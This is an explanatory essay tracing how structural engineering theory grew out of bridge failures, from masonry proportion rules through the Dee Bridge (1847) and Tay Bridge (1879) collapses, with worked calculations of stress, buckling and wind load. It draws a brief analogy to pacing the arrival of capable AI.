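# Bridge Collapses and the Slow Growth of Structural Engineering Theory

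## From rules of thumb to calculated bridges

Structural engineering deals with how bridges, buildings and other structures carry loads. Until the nineteenth century, bridge builders sized most parts by rules of thumb based on the proportions of earlier bridges that had stood. From the 1840s engineers relied more and more on calculation, and today they can predict most of the ways a bridge might fail before anyone builds it. Several failures mark that change. The Dee Bridge in England collapsed in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in Canada in 1907, and two bridges in the United States, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 and the Silver Bridge in 1967. A group of steel box-girder bridges collapsed from 1969 to 1971, and in 2000 the London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed but did not fall.

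Each of these cases involved a failure mode, a distinct physical way a structure fails, that designers of the time did not know about or did not calculate properly. How long engineers took to master each one is also relevant to the current argument over whether to spread the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems over decades, so that people have time to learn how such systems fail.

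### Load and stress in one beam

A steel bar 2 m long and 100 mm square rests on a block at each end, and a two-tonne car hangs from its middle. The load on the bar is the car's weight, about 20 kilonewtons (1 kN is roughly the weight of 100 kg). The bar's own weight is also a load, but at 1.6 kN it is small enough to leave out here.

The bar sags by about 2 mm. This bending slightly shortens the top face of the bar and lengthens the bottom face, so the steel at the top is in compression (squeezed) and the steel at the bottom is in tension (stretched). Halfway down, the steel is in neither. Stress is the force per unit area inside the material. Engineers measure it in megapascals (MPa), and 1 MPa is one newton per square millimetre.

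To find the stress, an engineer first works out the bending moment, the turning effect of the load on the bar. For a load at mid-span, this equals the load times the span divided by four, here 20 × 2 / 4 = 10 kN m. Dividing the moment by bh²/6, where b is the bar's width and h its depth, gives a stress of 60 MPa at the top and bottom faces. Ordinary structural steel yields (stretches without springing back) at about 250 MPa, which the faces of this bar would reach under a load of about 83 kN. The factor of safety is the calculated load a structure can bear divided by the load the designer expects it to carry. For the bar and the car, it is 83/20, or a little over 4.

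A safety factor of 4 leaves room for poor steel, careless work and heavier cars, but it protects only against the failure mode considered in the calculation. For example, a calculation for a single load omits fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads that would do no harm if applied once.

### Why masons could build by proportion

Medieval masons set the thickness of a wall, arch or buttress as a fraction of the span instead of making such calculations. Huerta (2006), in *Galileo was Wrong*, quotes a late Gothic manual whose author derived the parts of a church from the span of its choir. The wall was to be a tenth of that span and the buttresses three tenths, and the mason then sized the ribs and window mullions from the thickness of the wall. Renaissance builders, whose vaults were heavier, made their buttresses between a third and a half of the span.

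The Cambridge engineer Heyman, in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, finds numerical rules of this kind in the Book of Ezekiel, a few chapters of which preserve part of a builder's manual of about 600 BC, and in the Roman writer Vitruvius. Builders had arrived at these rules by trial and error, but they did not always remember the reasons for them. Heyman (2025), in *Some Historical Notes*, cites the medieval disputes over how to continue Milan cathedral, in which the old proportions persisted although their intuitive justification was apparently being forgotten.

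Oddly, such rules worked even though they ignored size. Builders used the same fraction for a chapel and a cathedral. The rules worked because of how an arch stands up.

In a stone arch, each wedge-shaped stone pushes on the next, and the push travels down to the ground on either side, where it acts outwards as well as downwards. The line of thrust connects the points where this push acts on each joint. In 1675 the English scientist Robert Hooke saw that this line has the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down. Stone resists squeezing well, but the joints between stones hardly resist pulling apart, so the line has to stay inside the masonry. Where it touches the upper or lower surface of the arch, the joint opens on the opposite side and works as a hinge. An arch with three hinges still stands, but a fourth allows it to fold and collapse.

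Stone arches therefore fail because of their shape, long before the stone crushes. For a semicircular arch, the thinnest ring that can contain the line of thrust is about 1/18 of the span. Huerta works through an example in medium sandstone with a span of 18 m, where the minimum thickness is 1 m. Adding just 80 mm would keep the stress at a fifth of the stone's crushing strength, but the arch would still be on the verge of collapse. A designer who considers shape would instead double the minimum to 2 m, and any master mason could recognise that ring as safe by looking at it.

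The stresses in old masonry are surprisingly low. According to Heyman's round figures, the stress in the piers under a cathedral tower is less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength, while the stress in flying buttresses is about a hundredth and in infill panels a thousandth. A column of medium sandstone could rise 2 km before its own weight crushed the base, whereas the vault of Beauvais, the tallest Gothic cathedral, is 48 m high.

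Doubling every dimension of an arch makes each stone eight times as heavy. All the forces grow in the same ratio, so the line of thrust keeps its shape and its place within the ring, and the large arch is exactly as stable as the small one. The stress doubles, because eight times the force acts on four times the area, but this is harmless when the original stress is a hundredth of what the stone can take. Huerta shows that the dome of San Biagio in Montepulciano, which spans 14 m, and that of St Peter's in Rome, which spans 42 m, have much the same proportions.

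Huerta's case relies in places on the survival of old buildings, but those still standing are a selected sample because the bad ones fell down and nobody counts them. The mechanical argument does not depend on survival. In 1966 Heyman showed that a theorem from the design of steel frames also applies to masonry. If a designer can find even one pattern of forces that balances the loads and lies wholly within the stone, the structure will not collapse under those loads. The proof assumes that the stone never crushes, that the joints carry no tension and that the stones do not slide. All three assumptions are close to the truth for ordinary masonry.

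The rules had limits of validity, meaning a range of sizes, materials and loads within which a design method has been shown to hold. For the sandstone above, Huerta calculates that crushing would begin to matter as much as shape at a span of about 128 m. The great medieval bridge at Trezzo in Italy, built in the 1370s, spanned 72 m, and builders did not exceed that until after 1900. Masons thus stayed within the limit, though they could not have stated it. The argument also applies only to structures that carry mainly their own weight. An iron beam under a railway train meets none of these conditions, because it works partly in tension, the train is heavy relative to the beam, and the beam may be slender enough to fail sideways.

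### From Galileo's beam to Navier's lectures

Galileo opened his *Two New Sciences* (1638) by arguing against scaling structures up in proportion. If a builder enlarges a beam and keeps its shape, he argued, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its cross-sectional area, and so its strength, grows only with the square. A big enough beam must therefore break under its own weight. Engineers call this the square-cube law. It holds for beams, and Galileo was wrong only to extend it to "palaces" and "temples", where shape, not strength, determines whether the building stands.

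Galileo also wrongly assumed that a beam fixed in a wall at one end turns about its bottom edge, with the whole cross-section in tension and none of it in compression. His formula correctly makes strength proportional to the area times the depth, but it gives three times the correct strength for a rectangular beam of elastic material. As Huerta recounts, the French physicist Edme Mariotte hinted at the correction in 1686, Antoine Parent published the first correct analysis in 1713, and Charles-Augustin Coulomb gave a complete theory of bending in 1773. Some handbooks still repeated Galileo's error after 1800.

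Columns have a trouble of their own. Press on the ends of a thin ruler and it bows out suddenly to one side, under a force that could never crush it. This is buckling, the sudden sideways bending of a slender part under compression. The Dutch physicist Petrus van Musschenbroek published tests of it in 1729, which Godoy and Elishakoff (2020), in *The Experimental Contribution of Petrus Van Musschenbroek*, call apparently the first study of column buckling. The Swiss mathematician Euler, in *Leonhard Euler's Elastic Curves* (the English title of an appendix that he published in 1744), derived the load from theory:

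P = π²EI/L²

P is the load at which the column buckles, and L is the column's length. E is the stiffness of the material, about 200,000 MPa for steel. I measures how the material is distributed about the middle of the cross-section, and for a square of side b it is b⁴/12. This form of the formula applies to a column with pinned ends, which can turn but cannot move sideways.

If the same steel bar, still 100 mm square but now 10 m long, stands upright between two pins, I is 8.33 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴ and the formula gives a buckling load P of about 165 kN. The steel would yield in plain compression at 250 MPa over 10,000 mm², or 2,500 kN, so the bar buckles at about 7% of its yield load. A 2 m bar has a buckling load twenty-five times higher, about 4,100 kN, so it yields before it buckles. The two loads are equal at a length of about 2.6 m.

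The formula does not include the steel's strength, so a steel twice as strong but no stiffer would buckle at the same 165 kN. A designer who checked only the stress would find a safe-looking 16 MPa in a column that was about to buckle.

Euler's formula also has limits, since it describes a perfectly straight column whose material stays elastic. *Column Buckling Theory*, a survey of 239 years of work on the problem, covers the changes engineers had to make for columns that behave inelastically, either because of the metal itself or because of stresses left in hot-rolled steel as it cools. As late as 1893, the American engineer J. B. Johnson proposed a new formula for columns of moderate length, which yield and buckle at the same time. The Quebec disaster showed that large columns built up from several lighter pieces needed further theory.

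By the 1820s the pieces of structural theory existed, but they were scattered through papers that few builders read. Claude-Louis Navier (1785–1836), who taught mechanics at the École des Ponts et Chaussées, the French state school for road and bridge engineers, did the most to bring them to engineers. He published his lectures on the mechanics of construction in 1826. Cannone and Friedlander (2003), in *Navier*, credit his textbooks with introducing the basic principles of engineering science to a field that had been almost completely empirical.

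Engineers next learned to calculate the forces in a truss, a frame of straight bars joined in triangles. If the joints can turn freely, each bar carries only tension or only compression. The forces must balance at every joint, so an engineer can start at one support and work along the frame, finding the force in each bar. In the simplest case, two bars lean together at 45 degrees and a third, the tie, joins their feet. If a 20 kN load hangs from the top, each leaning bar carries about 14 kN of compression and the tie carries 10 kN of tension. Squire Whipple, an American bridge builder, published a method for calculating whole bridge trusses in 1847, and European engineers followed within a few years. This greatly helped designers of iron bridges, who could now work out which bars had to resist buckling and how much force each had to take.

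### Navier's bridge in Paris

Navier had meanwhile tried to build a bridge using what he taught. In a suspension bridge, the roadway hangs from chains or cables that pass over towers and run down to anchorages in the ground. In the United States, James Finley had designed a simple type that country blacksmiths could make, and by 1820 Americans had built more than forty chain bridges. That year Samuel Brown, a retired naval captain, built a 133 m chain bridge across the Tweed. The French authorities sent Navier to Britain in 1821 and again in 1823 to study the new bridges.

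Picon (1988), in *Navier and the Introduction of Suspension Bridges in France*, sees a change of method in Navier's 1823 report. Navier replaced proportions with formulas and gave the limits within which each agreed with experiment. He used British and French tests to set a rule that chains must be thick enough for the stress at which they fail to always be more than three times the greatest tension they have to carry. He also calculated that carriages disturb longer and heavier suspension bridges less, and he thought single spans of nearly 500 m were possible, at a time when the widest stone arches reached about 60 m.

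Navier's report included his own design for a bridge across the Seine opposite the Invalides. Its span was 170 m according to Picon and Bridgemeister's *1826* (2003), an entry in an inventory of suspension bridges, but 155 m according to Cannone and Friedlander. Navier admitted that Paris did not urgently need a bridge there, but he wanted a monument and a demonstration that mathematical analysis could guide construction. Work began in August 1824.

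The anchorages were the weak point. Each chain would pull with more than a million pounds of force, about 4,400 kN. Navier added up the forces and concluded that a fairly slim buttress, placed in exactly the right spot, could hold the chain. As far as Cannone and Friedlander can tell, he tested no scale model, and he added no extra strength to allow for error. Yet he himself had written that the sideways resistance of earth depends on its cohesion, whose value was "subject to great uncertainty". A committee of experts had already questioned the strength of the buttresses.

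In July 1826, when workers hung the roadway from the chains, small cracks appeared in the anchorages. On the night of 6 September a water main burst near the buttresses on the Champs-Élysées side and flooded the ground around them. The cracks widened, the buttresses shifted, and the towers on that bank tilted towards the river. Engineers at first put the cost of rescuing the bridge at 1 to 2% of the contract price, according to Parisian Fields' *The Paris Bridge That Never Was* (2014). The contractor could hardly have prevented the trouble, since the contract bound him to the official specification and had no clause allowing him to suggest changes. He and the state engineers quarrelled over who should pay. The main financial backer died, and the city council, which had opposed the scheme from the start, used the trouble to attack it. The project ended in the spring of 1827, and workers took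 the bridge down.

Navier's critics overstated the case when they treated this as a defeat for mathematics. The damage was repairable, and politics and money ended the project. Cannone and Friedlander think his type of anchorage was probably workable, and point out that the Brooklyn Bridge later used the same idea. The ground failed, while the chains, for which Navier had both a theory and a safety factor of three, held. For the ground he had a formula but, by his own account, no reliable number to put into it, and he added no extra stone or earth to make up for that.

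French engineers built some 400 suspension bridges in the thirty years or so after 1830, by Picon's account, and then nearly abandoned the type after collapses at Angers in 1850 and La Roche-Bernard in 1852. Navier's theory had not dealt with rusting cables or insufficiently stiff decks, both of which turned out to matter.

### Three dates for each failure mode

With so much theory in print by 1850, it is hard to say when engineers "understood" a given failure mode. The word can mean that somebody had seen the thing happen, that somebody could predict it, or that an ordinary designer could no longer overlook it. These can lie many decades apart, so each failure mode needs three dates:

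- The first sign is the earliest documented failure, test or warning that showed the behaviour.
- The theory date is the year in which a published theory could first predict the behaviour in the kind of structure concerned.
- The rule date is the year in which a code or standard procedure first made ordinary designers guard against it.

The bending of beams shows why a single date would mislead. Parent had the correct analysis in 1713, but nearly ninety years later a builder could still find a handbook that overstated a beam's strength threefold. The 1713 date is therefore right for the science but far too early for building practice. A long gap between the first sign and the theory date means that the physics was hard or nobody was working on it. A long gap between the theory date and the rule date has other causes, such as poor teaching or a profession that saw no reason to change.

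The theory date also depends on the kind of structure concerned. Euler's formula of 1744 covers the buckling of a slender solid bar, but plates and built-up columns buckle in ways it does not describe. Using 1744 as the theory date for every later buckling failure would therefore make engineers look far more negligent than they were.

Some of the dates are matters of judgement. Musschenbroek's tests of 1729 can be counted as the first sign of column buckling, but Leonardo da Vinci had made notes on the strength of columns more than two centuries earlier, and historians disagree about how much such notes should count. The order of the dates also varies. For arches, masons had safe rules some two thousand years before Hooke explained the line of thrust.

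A rule of thumb that predates its theory is safe only within the range of structures that produced it, and builders seldom stay within that range. In *Why Things Break*, Petroski (2007) describes how engineers working on structures of all kinds naturally tend to extend a successful type to longer and longer spans, with lower and lower factors of safety.

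## The Dee Bridge, 1847: cast-iron girders

A railway needs a stiff, nearly level track, often with little height to spare above the road or river below. According to Pole, in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, neither kind of iron bridge in use around 1830 suited most such sites, because suspension bridges were too unsteady for locomotives and arches took up too much height. Engineers turned to the straight iron beam, or girder, and they needed many. Robert Stephenson, a leading railway engineer of the time, estimated that the United Kingdom had built at least 25,000 railway bridges by 1856.

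Stephenson was chief engineer of the Chester and Holyhead Railway, whose bridge over the River Dee at Chester opened to local traffic in November 1846. On 24 May 1847 one of its girders broke under a passenger train, and five people died.

### Three castings and a set of rods

Cast iron, poured into moulds, was cheap and very strong in compression, but brittle and weak in tension. Wrought iron, hammered or rolled into bars and plates, took tension well but cost more. Dempsey's *Tubular and Other Iron Girder Bridges* (1850) gave 40 ft (12 m) as the usual limit for a single cast-iron girder under railway trains. For longer spans, builders bolted two or more castings end to end and added wrought-iron rods to take some of the tension. One of these trussed girders, over the River Lea, had two castings and spanned 66 ft (20 m).

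Such bridges had carried trains since about 1830, and as Petroski recounts, the Dee Bridge was the longest of them. Stephenson first planned five arches. In *Design Complacency*, a review of earlier accounts, Velez (2013) reports that engineers thought the riverbed too weak for the heavy piers, so Stephenson changed to three spans of 98 ft (30 m). Each span was nearly 10 ft longer than any earlier trussed girder. Cast iron was too brittle for pieces longer than about 35 ft, so each girder at Chester was made of three castings.

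The girder was I-shaped in cross-section, with a vertical plate (the web) between a narrow top flange and a much wider bottom one. Each track ran between two girders, on a timber deck whose joists rested on the inner edges of the bottom flanges. The rods ran level along the bottom of the middle casting, then sloped up to brackets on top of the girder at each end.

The rods did not work as Stephenson intended. Dempsey pointed out that a cast-iron girder can bend only a little before it breaks, so the rods had to take up load before the girder bent dangerously. That meant keeping their length exactly right through every change of temperature, which he thought impossible. Captain John Simmons of the Royal Engineers investigated the collapse for the government and found the rods loose. Tight rods would have done some harm too. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* calls their arrangement a fatal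 mistake because they pulled on the ends of the girder well above its neutral axis (the level at which the iron is in neither tension nor compression) and so bent it in the same direction as the load. Tight rods should still have given some relief in the middle of the span, where they ran low.

### Hodgkinson's formula

Nobody could calculate how much the rods added, so the strength of the bridge on paper was that of the cast iron alone. For this, engineers used a formula that Eaton Hodgkinson had drawn from breaking tests on cast-iron beams in Manchester around 1830:

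W = 26ad/L

W is the load, in tons, that breaks the beam when hung from its middle. (A British ton weighs about 10 kN.) The bottom flange has area a, in square inches, and the beam has depth d and span L, both in inches.

Hodgkinson found the number 26 by experiment, but simple bending theory explains it. A load W at mid-span produces a bending moment of WL/4. The bottom flange resists this moment in tension, and the iron above resists it in compression at a distance of roughly d from the flange. If the flange tears at a stress f, the beam breaks when fad equals WL/4, so W equals 4fad/L. Setting 4f equal to 26 gives a tearing stress of 6.5 tons per square inch, or about 100 MPa, which is close to the tensile strength of the cast iron of the time.

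The Dee girder was 45 inches deep, and its bottom flange was 24 inches wide and 2½ inches thick, giving the flange an area of 60 square inches. For a span of 1,176 inches, the formula gives 26 × 60 × 45 / 1,176, or about 60 tons. Henry Robertson, engineer of the railway whose train had fallen, gave figures at the inquest of 61¼ tons by this method and 56 tons by another of Hodgkinson's formulas.

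Robertson then added up the load on one pair of girders, counting a spread-out weight as half the same weight at the middle. He put the deck at about 10 tons, the engine and tender at 32, and a layer of stone added on the day of the accident at 12½. *The Morning Post* garbled his total, but the items add up to about 54 tons. Two girders that each broke at 56 tons would have had a factor of safety of about 2.1, when accepted practice was three or four. Robertson also left out the girders' own weight, so the real margin was smaller. Velez and UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* both put the factor of safety at about 1.5.

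The formula also leaves out the top flange. Hodgkinson had found that cast iron resists compression several times better than tension, so an economical beam has a small top flange. At Chester the areas of the bottom and top flanges were in the ratio 16 to 3. The formula assumes that this small flange will hold, however long and thin it is. It also assumes a steady load directly under the web, whereas at Chester the deck pressed on one edge of the bottom flange and the trains moved. Hodgkinson had tested much shorter beams, loaded at the centre. Stephenson had gone beyond the formula's limits of validity (see the previous section), and no calculation available to him could have shown this.

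### The evening of 24 May

On 20 May 1847 a burning coal, probably from a locomotive, set fire to the timber deck of a bridge at Hanwell, west of London, built by Stephenson's friend and rival Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Mirli Books' *Brunel's GWR Skew Bridge at Hanwell III Disaster* links this fire to Stephenson's order four days later to cover the Dee Bridge's planks with five inches of broken stone, or ballast, to keep cinders off them. He inspected the bridge that morning, and workers laid the ballast that afternoon. The official report gave its weight as 18 tons, while Robertson gave 25.

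Six trains had crossed safely that day before the 6.15 pm from Chester, which was the first to cross after workers had laid the stone. Near the middle of the third span, the driver felt the rails sink and put on full steam. The engine reached the bank, dragging its tender (the fuel wagon) off the rails behind it, and the carriages fell into the river. The *Illustrated London News* of 29 May, in a University of Liverpool transcript, listed 13 people injured, but later accounts, including Velez and UNC Charlotte, give 18.

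Several warnings preceded the collapse. Before the bridge was complete, Stephenson had replaced a cracked casting, which he blamed on a manufacturing fault. Painters working under the deck had seen the girders sag 3 to 5 inches under passing trains, and one of them measured 5½ inches on a girder that later broke and had to be replaced. In load tests at the foundry, the girders had sagged 2½ inches at most. Stephenson and his staff apparently never heard about the painters' measurements. William Fairbairn, an engineer who worked closely with Stephenson, had also warned him about cast-iron girders a few months before construction, according to the National Transport Trust's *Dee Bridge Chester*.

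### Why the girder broke

Stephenson, whose reputation and possibly his liberty were at stake, told the inquest that the train had left the rails and struck the girder from the side. Several prominent engineers supported him. Joseph Locke claimed that the broken pieces proved a side blow, in evidence later read out in the House of Commons and printed in Hansard's *Railway Accidents*. The tender had indeed come off the rails and scraped along the parapet, but the driver had felt the rails sink before he put on steam, and eyewitnesses said that the girder broke first. The coroner steered the jury away from a finding of negligence, but it unanimously rejected Stephenson's account and blamed a girder too weak for fast trains.

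Simmons and the civil engineer James Walker, who wrote the official report, had to explain why the bridge fell when it had already carried heavier trains, including three linked trains weighing about 90 tons at its opening. They believed that even with the new stone, the total load did not exceed what the bridge had borne before. According to Petroski, they concluded that repeated heavy loads weaken a cast-iron girder. This was an early description of fatigue, which engineers took another century to understand well. Their evidence was indirect, since they inferred the weakening from the bridge's earlier success and had not watched a crack grow.

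In recent decades most engineers who studied the case have preferred a different explanation, sideways buckling. Because the deck rested on the inner edge of the bottom flange, each train twisted the girder as well as bending it. The narrow top flange was in compression along its whole length and had nothing to hold it in line, so it could bow sideways like Euler's column and carry the rest of the girder with it. UNC Charlotte, following an earlier book by Petroski, considers this the most likely cause. Robertson's evidence at the inquest fits this explanation. He said that the metal bulged at the top of the web where the girder had parted, and he concluded that the top flange had failed first, in compression.

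The National Transport Trust objects that buckling does not explain the brittle cracking. The objection is not decisive, because a brittle girder that bows sideways will crack on the side that stretches, and Petroski describes the fracture as following from the buckling. The theory is harder to reconcile with the inquest testimony of Thomas Jones, a milkman watching from another bridge some 640 m away, who said he saw a crack open in the middle of the girder from the bottom upwards.

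Peter Lewis, a materials engineer at the Open University, begins his explanation with the bottom flange. Where the web met the flange, the girders had a cavetto moulding, a hollow curve of the kind carpenters use for decoration. Stress concentrates at sharp corners like those of the moulding. Lewis and his colleague Colin Gagg made a scale model of the section in transparent plastic, bent one side of its lower flange as the deck had done, and viewed it under polarised light, which shows stress as coloured bands. The stress was highest at the corners of the moulding. They argue that a crack started there from a small flaw in the casting and grew with each train, until the added stone and the 6.15 broke the girder.

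The experiment shows where a crack would probably have started, but not whether one did. Nobody can now check, because parts of the broken girder were lost in the river. Lewis's explanation best fits Jones's testimony and the bridge's record of carrying heavier trains, while buckling best fits the bulge that Robertson described. Both could also have contributed, since a girder with a cracked bottom flange would have been less able to resist twisting.

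### The commission and the end of the trussed girder

The jury had said that "no girder bridge of so brittle and treacherous a metal as cast iron alone" was safe for passenger trains, even with rods, and it asked the government to examine the hundred or so similar bridges. The Railway Commissioners sent a circular to the railway companies, and most replied with details and drawings of their iron bridges. The National Archives' *Railway Commissioners Returns and Plans of Iron Bridges* fill three volumes. The government also appointed a royal commission on the use of iron in railway structures, with Hodgkinson among its members. The commission reported in 1849.

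The commission's experimenters used a machine to bend cast-iron bars repeatedly. Bars bent to half their breaking deflection broke in fewer than 900 bends, while those bent to a third survived thousands. The Dee Bridge had been open for about 200 days. If six trains a day was typical, each track had carried some 600, and with a factor of safety of 1.5 the girders would have been working at about two thirds of their breaking load. The comparison is rough, because the girders always carried the bridge's own weight, whereas the test bars sprang back after each bend, but it makes failure by repeated loading within seven months plausible.

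To study moving loads, the experimenters ran a loaded carriage down a slope and across a pair of cast-iron bars 9 ft long. The bars sagged 0.6 inches when the carriage stood still and 1.5 inches when it crossed at 30 miles an hour. The effect was far smaller on real bridges, which were much heavier in relation to their loads. One bridge sagged about a seventh more at 50 miles an hour. Simmons's trials on the surviving spans at Chester had even produced slightly less sag under a moving engine than under one at rest. Speed alone therefore probably added little at Chester, although the jury's verdict had centred on it.

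The commissioners advised that the heaviest load on a cast-iron railway beam should never exceed a sixth of its breaking load, but they opposed any law prescribing how engineers designed bridges. Brunel had pressed them not to recommend one. When they asked him to condemn trussed cast-iron girders, he answered "By no means", but added that he avoided cast iron whenever he could.

Other engineers came to the same practical conclusion. Stephenson gave up the trussed girder for large spans. His High Level Bridge at Newcastle (1849) has cast-iron arches, where the metal is in compression, and wrought-iron ties between their feet. For the Britannia Bridge in Wales (1850) he used wrought-iron tubes. At Chester the railway put a timber frame under the old girders, dividing each span into three. Simmons tested the bridge in March 1848 with heavy trains at up to 40 miles an hour, and according to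 a newspaper report reprinted by Grace's Guide, no part sagged by more than three sixteenths of an inch. A wrought-iron bridge replaced the propped girders in 1870–71. Plain cast-iron girders, without rods, stayed in use longer, and one broke under a train at Norwood Junction, in south London, in 1891.

### A theory of sideways buckling

Euler's formula for columns was over a century old in 1847, but it could not predict the load at which a Dee Bridge girder would buckle. The top flange was 7½ inches wide and 1½ inches thick. As a separate pinned column 98 ft long, it would buckle at about 24 kN, yet each passing train put several hundred kilonewtons of compression into it. The bridge survived its first day because the web and bottom flange held the top flange in place. To predict when they would no longer do so, an engineer has to calculate the sideways bending and twisting of the whole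 beam together.

Ludwig Prandtl in Germany and A. G. M. Michell in Australia independently worked this out in 1899 for a beam in the form of a thin, deep strip. If its ends cannot twist and the bending moment is the same all along it, the strip buckles when the moment reaches

M = (π/L)√(EI × GJ)

L, E and I have the same meaning as in Euler's formula, with I taken for sideways bending. GJ measures the resistance to twisting. G, the material's stiffness in shear, is about 80,000 MPa for steel, and J is about hb³/3 for a strip of depth h and thickness b. A steel strip 200 mm deep, 10 mm thick and 3 m long will buckle at about 4.4 kN m. Calculated from stress alone, it would not yield until 16.7 kN m, so a designer who checked only stress would overestimate its strength by a factor of almost four.

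Stephen Timoshenko extended the theory to I-shaped beams from about 1905. The American Institute of Steel Construction included a simple version in its first standard specification, in 1923. Designers had to reduce the stress in a compression flange if its unsupported length was more than 15 times its width. At Chester this ratio was over 150. Some railway companies' specifications had set similar limits earlier, so the rule was in use by 1923 at the latest.

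Engineers still disagree about why the Dee girder broke, but if it buckled sideways, the 1847 collapse was the first sign that beams could fail this way. The theory of sideways buckling came in 1899, or about 1905 for girders with flanges, and a design rule followed in 1923 or a little before. Engineers had stopped building long trussed cast-iron girders by about 1850, half a century before anyone could calculate when one would buckle.

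## The Tay Bridge, 1879: wind load

After the Dee collapse, engineers stopped using cast iron for long girders but kept using it for columns, where the metal is in compression. Thomas Bouch, known for cheap railway viaducts, stood his girders on slender cast-iron columns braced with wrought-iron bars. He used the same kind of supports for the North British Railway's bridge over the Firth of Tay at Dundee, Scotland, which opened to passengers in June 1878. On 28 December 1879, its middle section fell in a gale with a train on it, killing everyone aboard.

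### The high girders

The bridge was nearly two miles long, the longest in the world at the time, and had 85 spans. The single track ran on top of the girders for most of its length. In the middle, where ships needed 88 ft (27 m) of headroom, Bouch raised thirteen spans and ran the trains between their girders. He first planned these "high girders" at 200 ft, but according to *Court of Inquiry Findings* he lengthened most of them to 245 ft (75 m) to save the cost of a pier.

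Bouch had intended to build brick piers on rock, but the rock lay much deeper than the trial borings had suggested, so he needed lighter piers. Each pier under the high girders had six cast-iron columns arranged in a hexagon on a masonry base. Flat wrought-iron ties ran diagonally between neighbouring columns to stop the pier leaning sideways. A bolt held each tie to a lug, a metal projection that the foundry cast in one piece with the column.

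Major-General Hutchinson inspected the bridge in February 1878 for the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety. According to extracts from the official reports, edited by Banerjee for the Victorian Web, Hutchinson sent six coupled locomotives, each weighing 73 tons, across at 40 miles an hour and saw only moderate sagging and no looseness in the bracing. He approved the bridge with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour and added that he would like to watch a train cross in a high wind.

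The train from Edinburgh entered the bridge at 7.13 pm, with the gale blowing almost straight across the track. A railwayman watching from the signal cabin saw sparks fly from the wheels for about three minutes, then a flash, after which he saw nothing more. All thirteen high girders had fallen. Divers found the train inside the fourth and fifth girders with the engine's throttle still open, so the driver probably had no warning. Fifty-nine people are known to have died. The official inquiry estimated from the tickets collected before the crossing that 74 or 75 people were on board.

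### What engineers knew about wind pressure

The English engineer John Smeaton published a table of wind pressures in 1759, in a paper on mills. It follows the rule

P = 0.005V²

where P is the pressure in pounds per square foot (lb/ft²) and V is the wind speed in miles an hour. A wind of 45 mph gives 10 lb/ft², 60 mph gives 18 and 100 mph gives 50. Smeaton regarded the values for the strongest winds as less certain.

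The greater difficulty was choosing the wind speed, V. Observatories usually recorded how many miles of wind passed in an hour, which averaged out gusts, and nobody knew whether a gust that struck a small gauge would also cover a whole bridge. Engineers' allowances therefore varied widely. Stephenson had assumed 20 lb/ft² for the Britannia Bridge, while American engineers used about 50 and the French 55. William Rankine, a professor at Glasgow, gave 55 in a textbook as the highest pressure seen in Britain, but William Pole, Bouch's adviser at the inquiry, doubted that any bridge designer took notice of it.

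In October 1869 Bouch wrote to Colonel William Yolland of the railway inspectorate to ask whether he had to consider wind on open lattice girders of up to 200 ft. Yolland answered that the Board of Trade did not consider wind for such girders. His answer did not cover the piers, and Bouch's longest spans later exceeded 200 ft. In 1873 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, advised on a suspension bridge that Bouch wanted to build over the Firth of Forth. Airy thought that gusts might reach 40 lb/ft² in places but that 10 lb/ft² was a reasonable average over a span of 1,600 ft.

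Bouch told the inquiry that he had discussed a wind pressure of 20 lb/ft² for the Tay but had followed the Forth advice, and so had made no special allowance for wind. Later writers usually give 10 lb/ft² as his design pressure. According to *Wind Theory*, he reckoned that at this pressure the columns would not lift and the ties would carry almost no force. Yet *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages* points out that he had used 30 lb/ft² for an earlier Forth design in 1866.

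Airy's reasoning was sound for a very long span, because a gust is seldom wide enough to press on all of it at once. A Tay span was less than a sixth as long, and Airy told the inquiry that a wind pressure of 40 lb/ft² could act over the whole of one.

### The court of inquiry

The Board of Trade appointed Henry Rothery, a lawyer and the government's Commissioner of Wrecks, to lead the investigation with Yolland and William Barlow, the president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. All three agreed that the cross-bracing and its fastenings had been too weak for the gale, that the foundry had worked without proper supervision, that trains had often exceeded the speed limit and that maintenance had been poor. Bouch had given the inspection of the finished bridge to Henry Noble, a bricklayer. In October 1878 Noble heard loose ties rattling and packed their joints with strips of iron, without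 telling Bouch.

Rothery wrote a separate report because he wanted to name the person responsible. He called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained" and held Bouch mainly to blame for all three. Yolland and Barlow replied that their instructions were to report causes, not to assign blame. They noted that neither the Board of Trade nor the profession had an agreed rule on wind pressure, and they asked the Board to establish one. Rothery thought engineers should settle the figure among themselves.

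Yolland was judging a bridge on which he had given advice. Robert Shiels, who has written several papers on the legal side of the disaster, argues that this made the inquiry procedurally unsound. Yolland's earlier role may also help explain why the engineers' report was gentler on Bouch, though their point about the missing rule was correct. The weakness was not obvious to other engineers either. According to The Engineer's *January 1880 the aftermath of the Tay Bridge disaster*, the journal found no clear fault in the design in its first analysis and expressed faith in the cross-bracing.

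Bouch argued that the wind had blown carriages off the rails and into the girders. A collision might have broken the nearest pier, but it does not easily explain why all twelve fell. Bouch died in October 1880, four months after the inquiry reported.

### From wind speed to broken ties

Martin and the structural engineer Iain MacLeod built a computer model of one pier in the 1990s to find how strong a wind would break it. They summarised and defended the results in *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited* (2004). They calculated the wind's pressure from its speed, then the resulting sideways force on the girders and train, and finally the forces in the columns and ties.

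The estimated wind pressure on the bridge was 28 lb/ft² at the upper limit of force 10 on the Beaufort scale (a 12-point scale of wind strength judged by its visible effects) and 36 lb/ft² at the upper limit of force 11. The sideways force on one span with a train in it was about 41 tons at force 10 and 55 tons at force 11.

This force acts at the top of a tall, narrow pier, so it tends to tip the pier over. Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, put the weight of the girders on each pier at nearly 300 tons, the pier itself at just over 100 and the train at well over 100, or about 500 tons together. For a rough calculation, suppose that the outermost columns stand 22 ft apart and the wind acts 90 ft above their feet. To tip the whole pier about its leeward edge (the side away from the wind), the wind's turning effect must exceed the weight times half the width, which is 500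 × 11 = 5,500 ton-feet. That takes a force of 5,500/90, or about 61 tons, which is more than the wind exerts at force 11.

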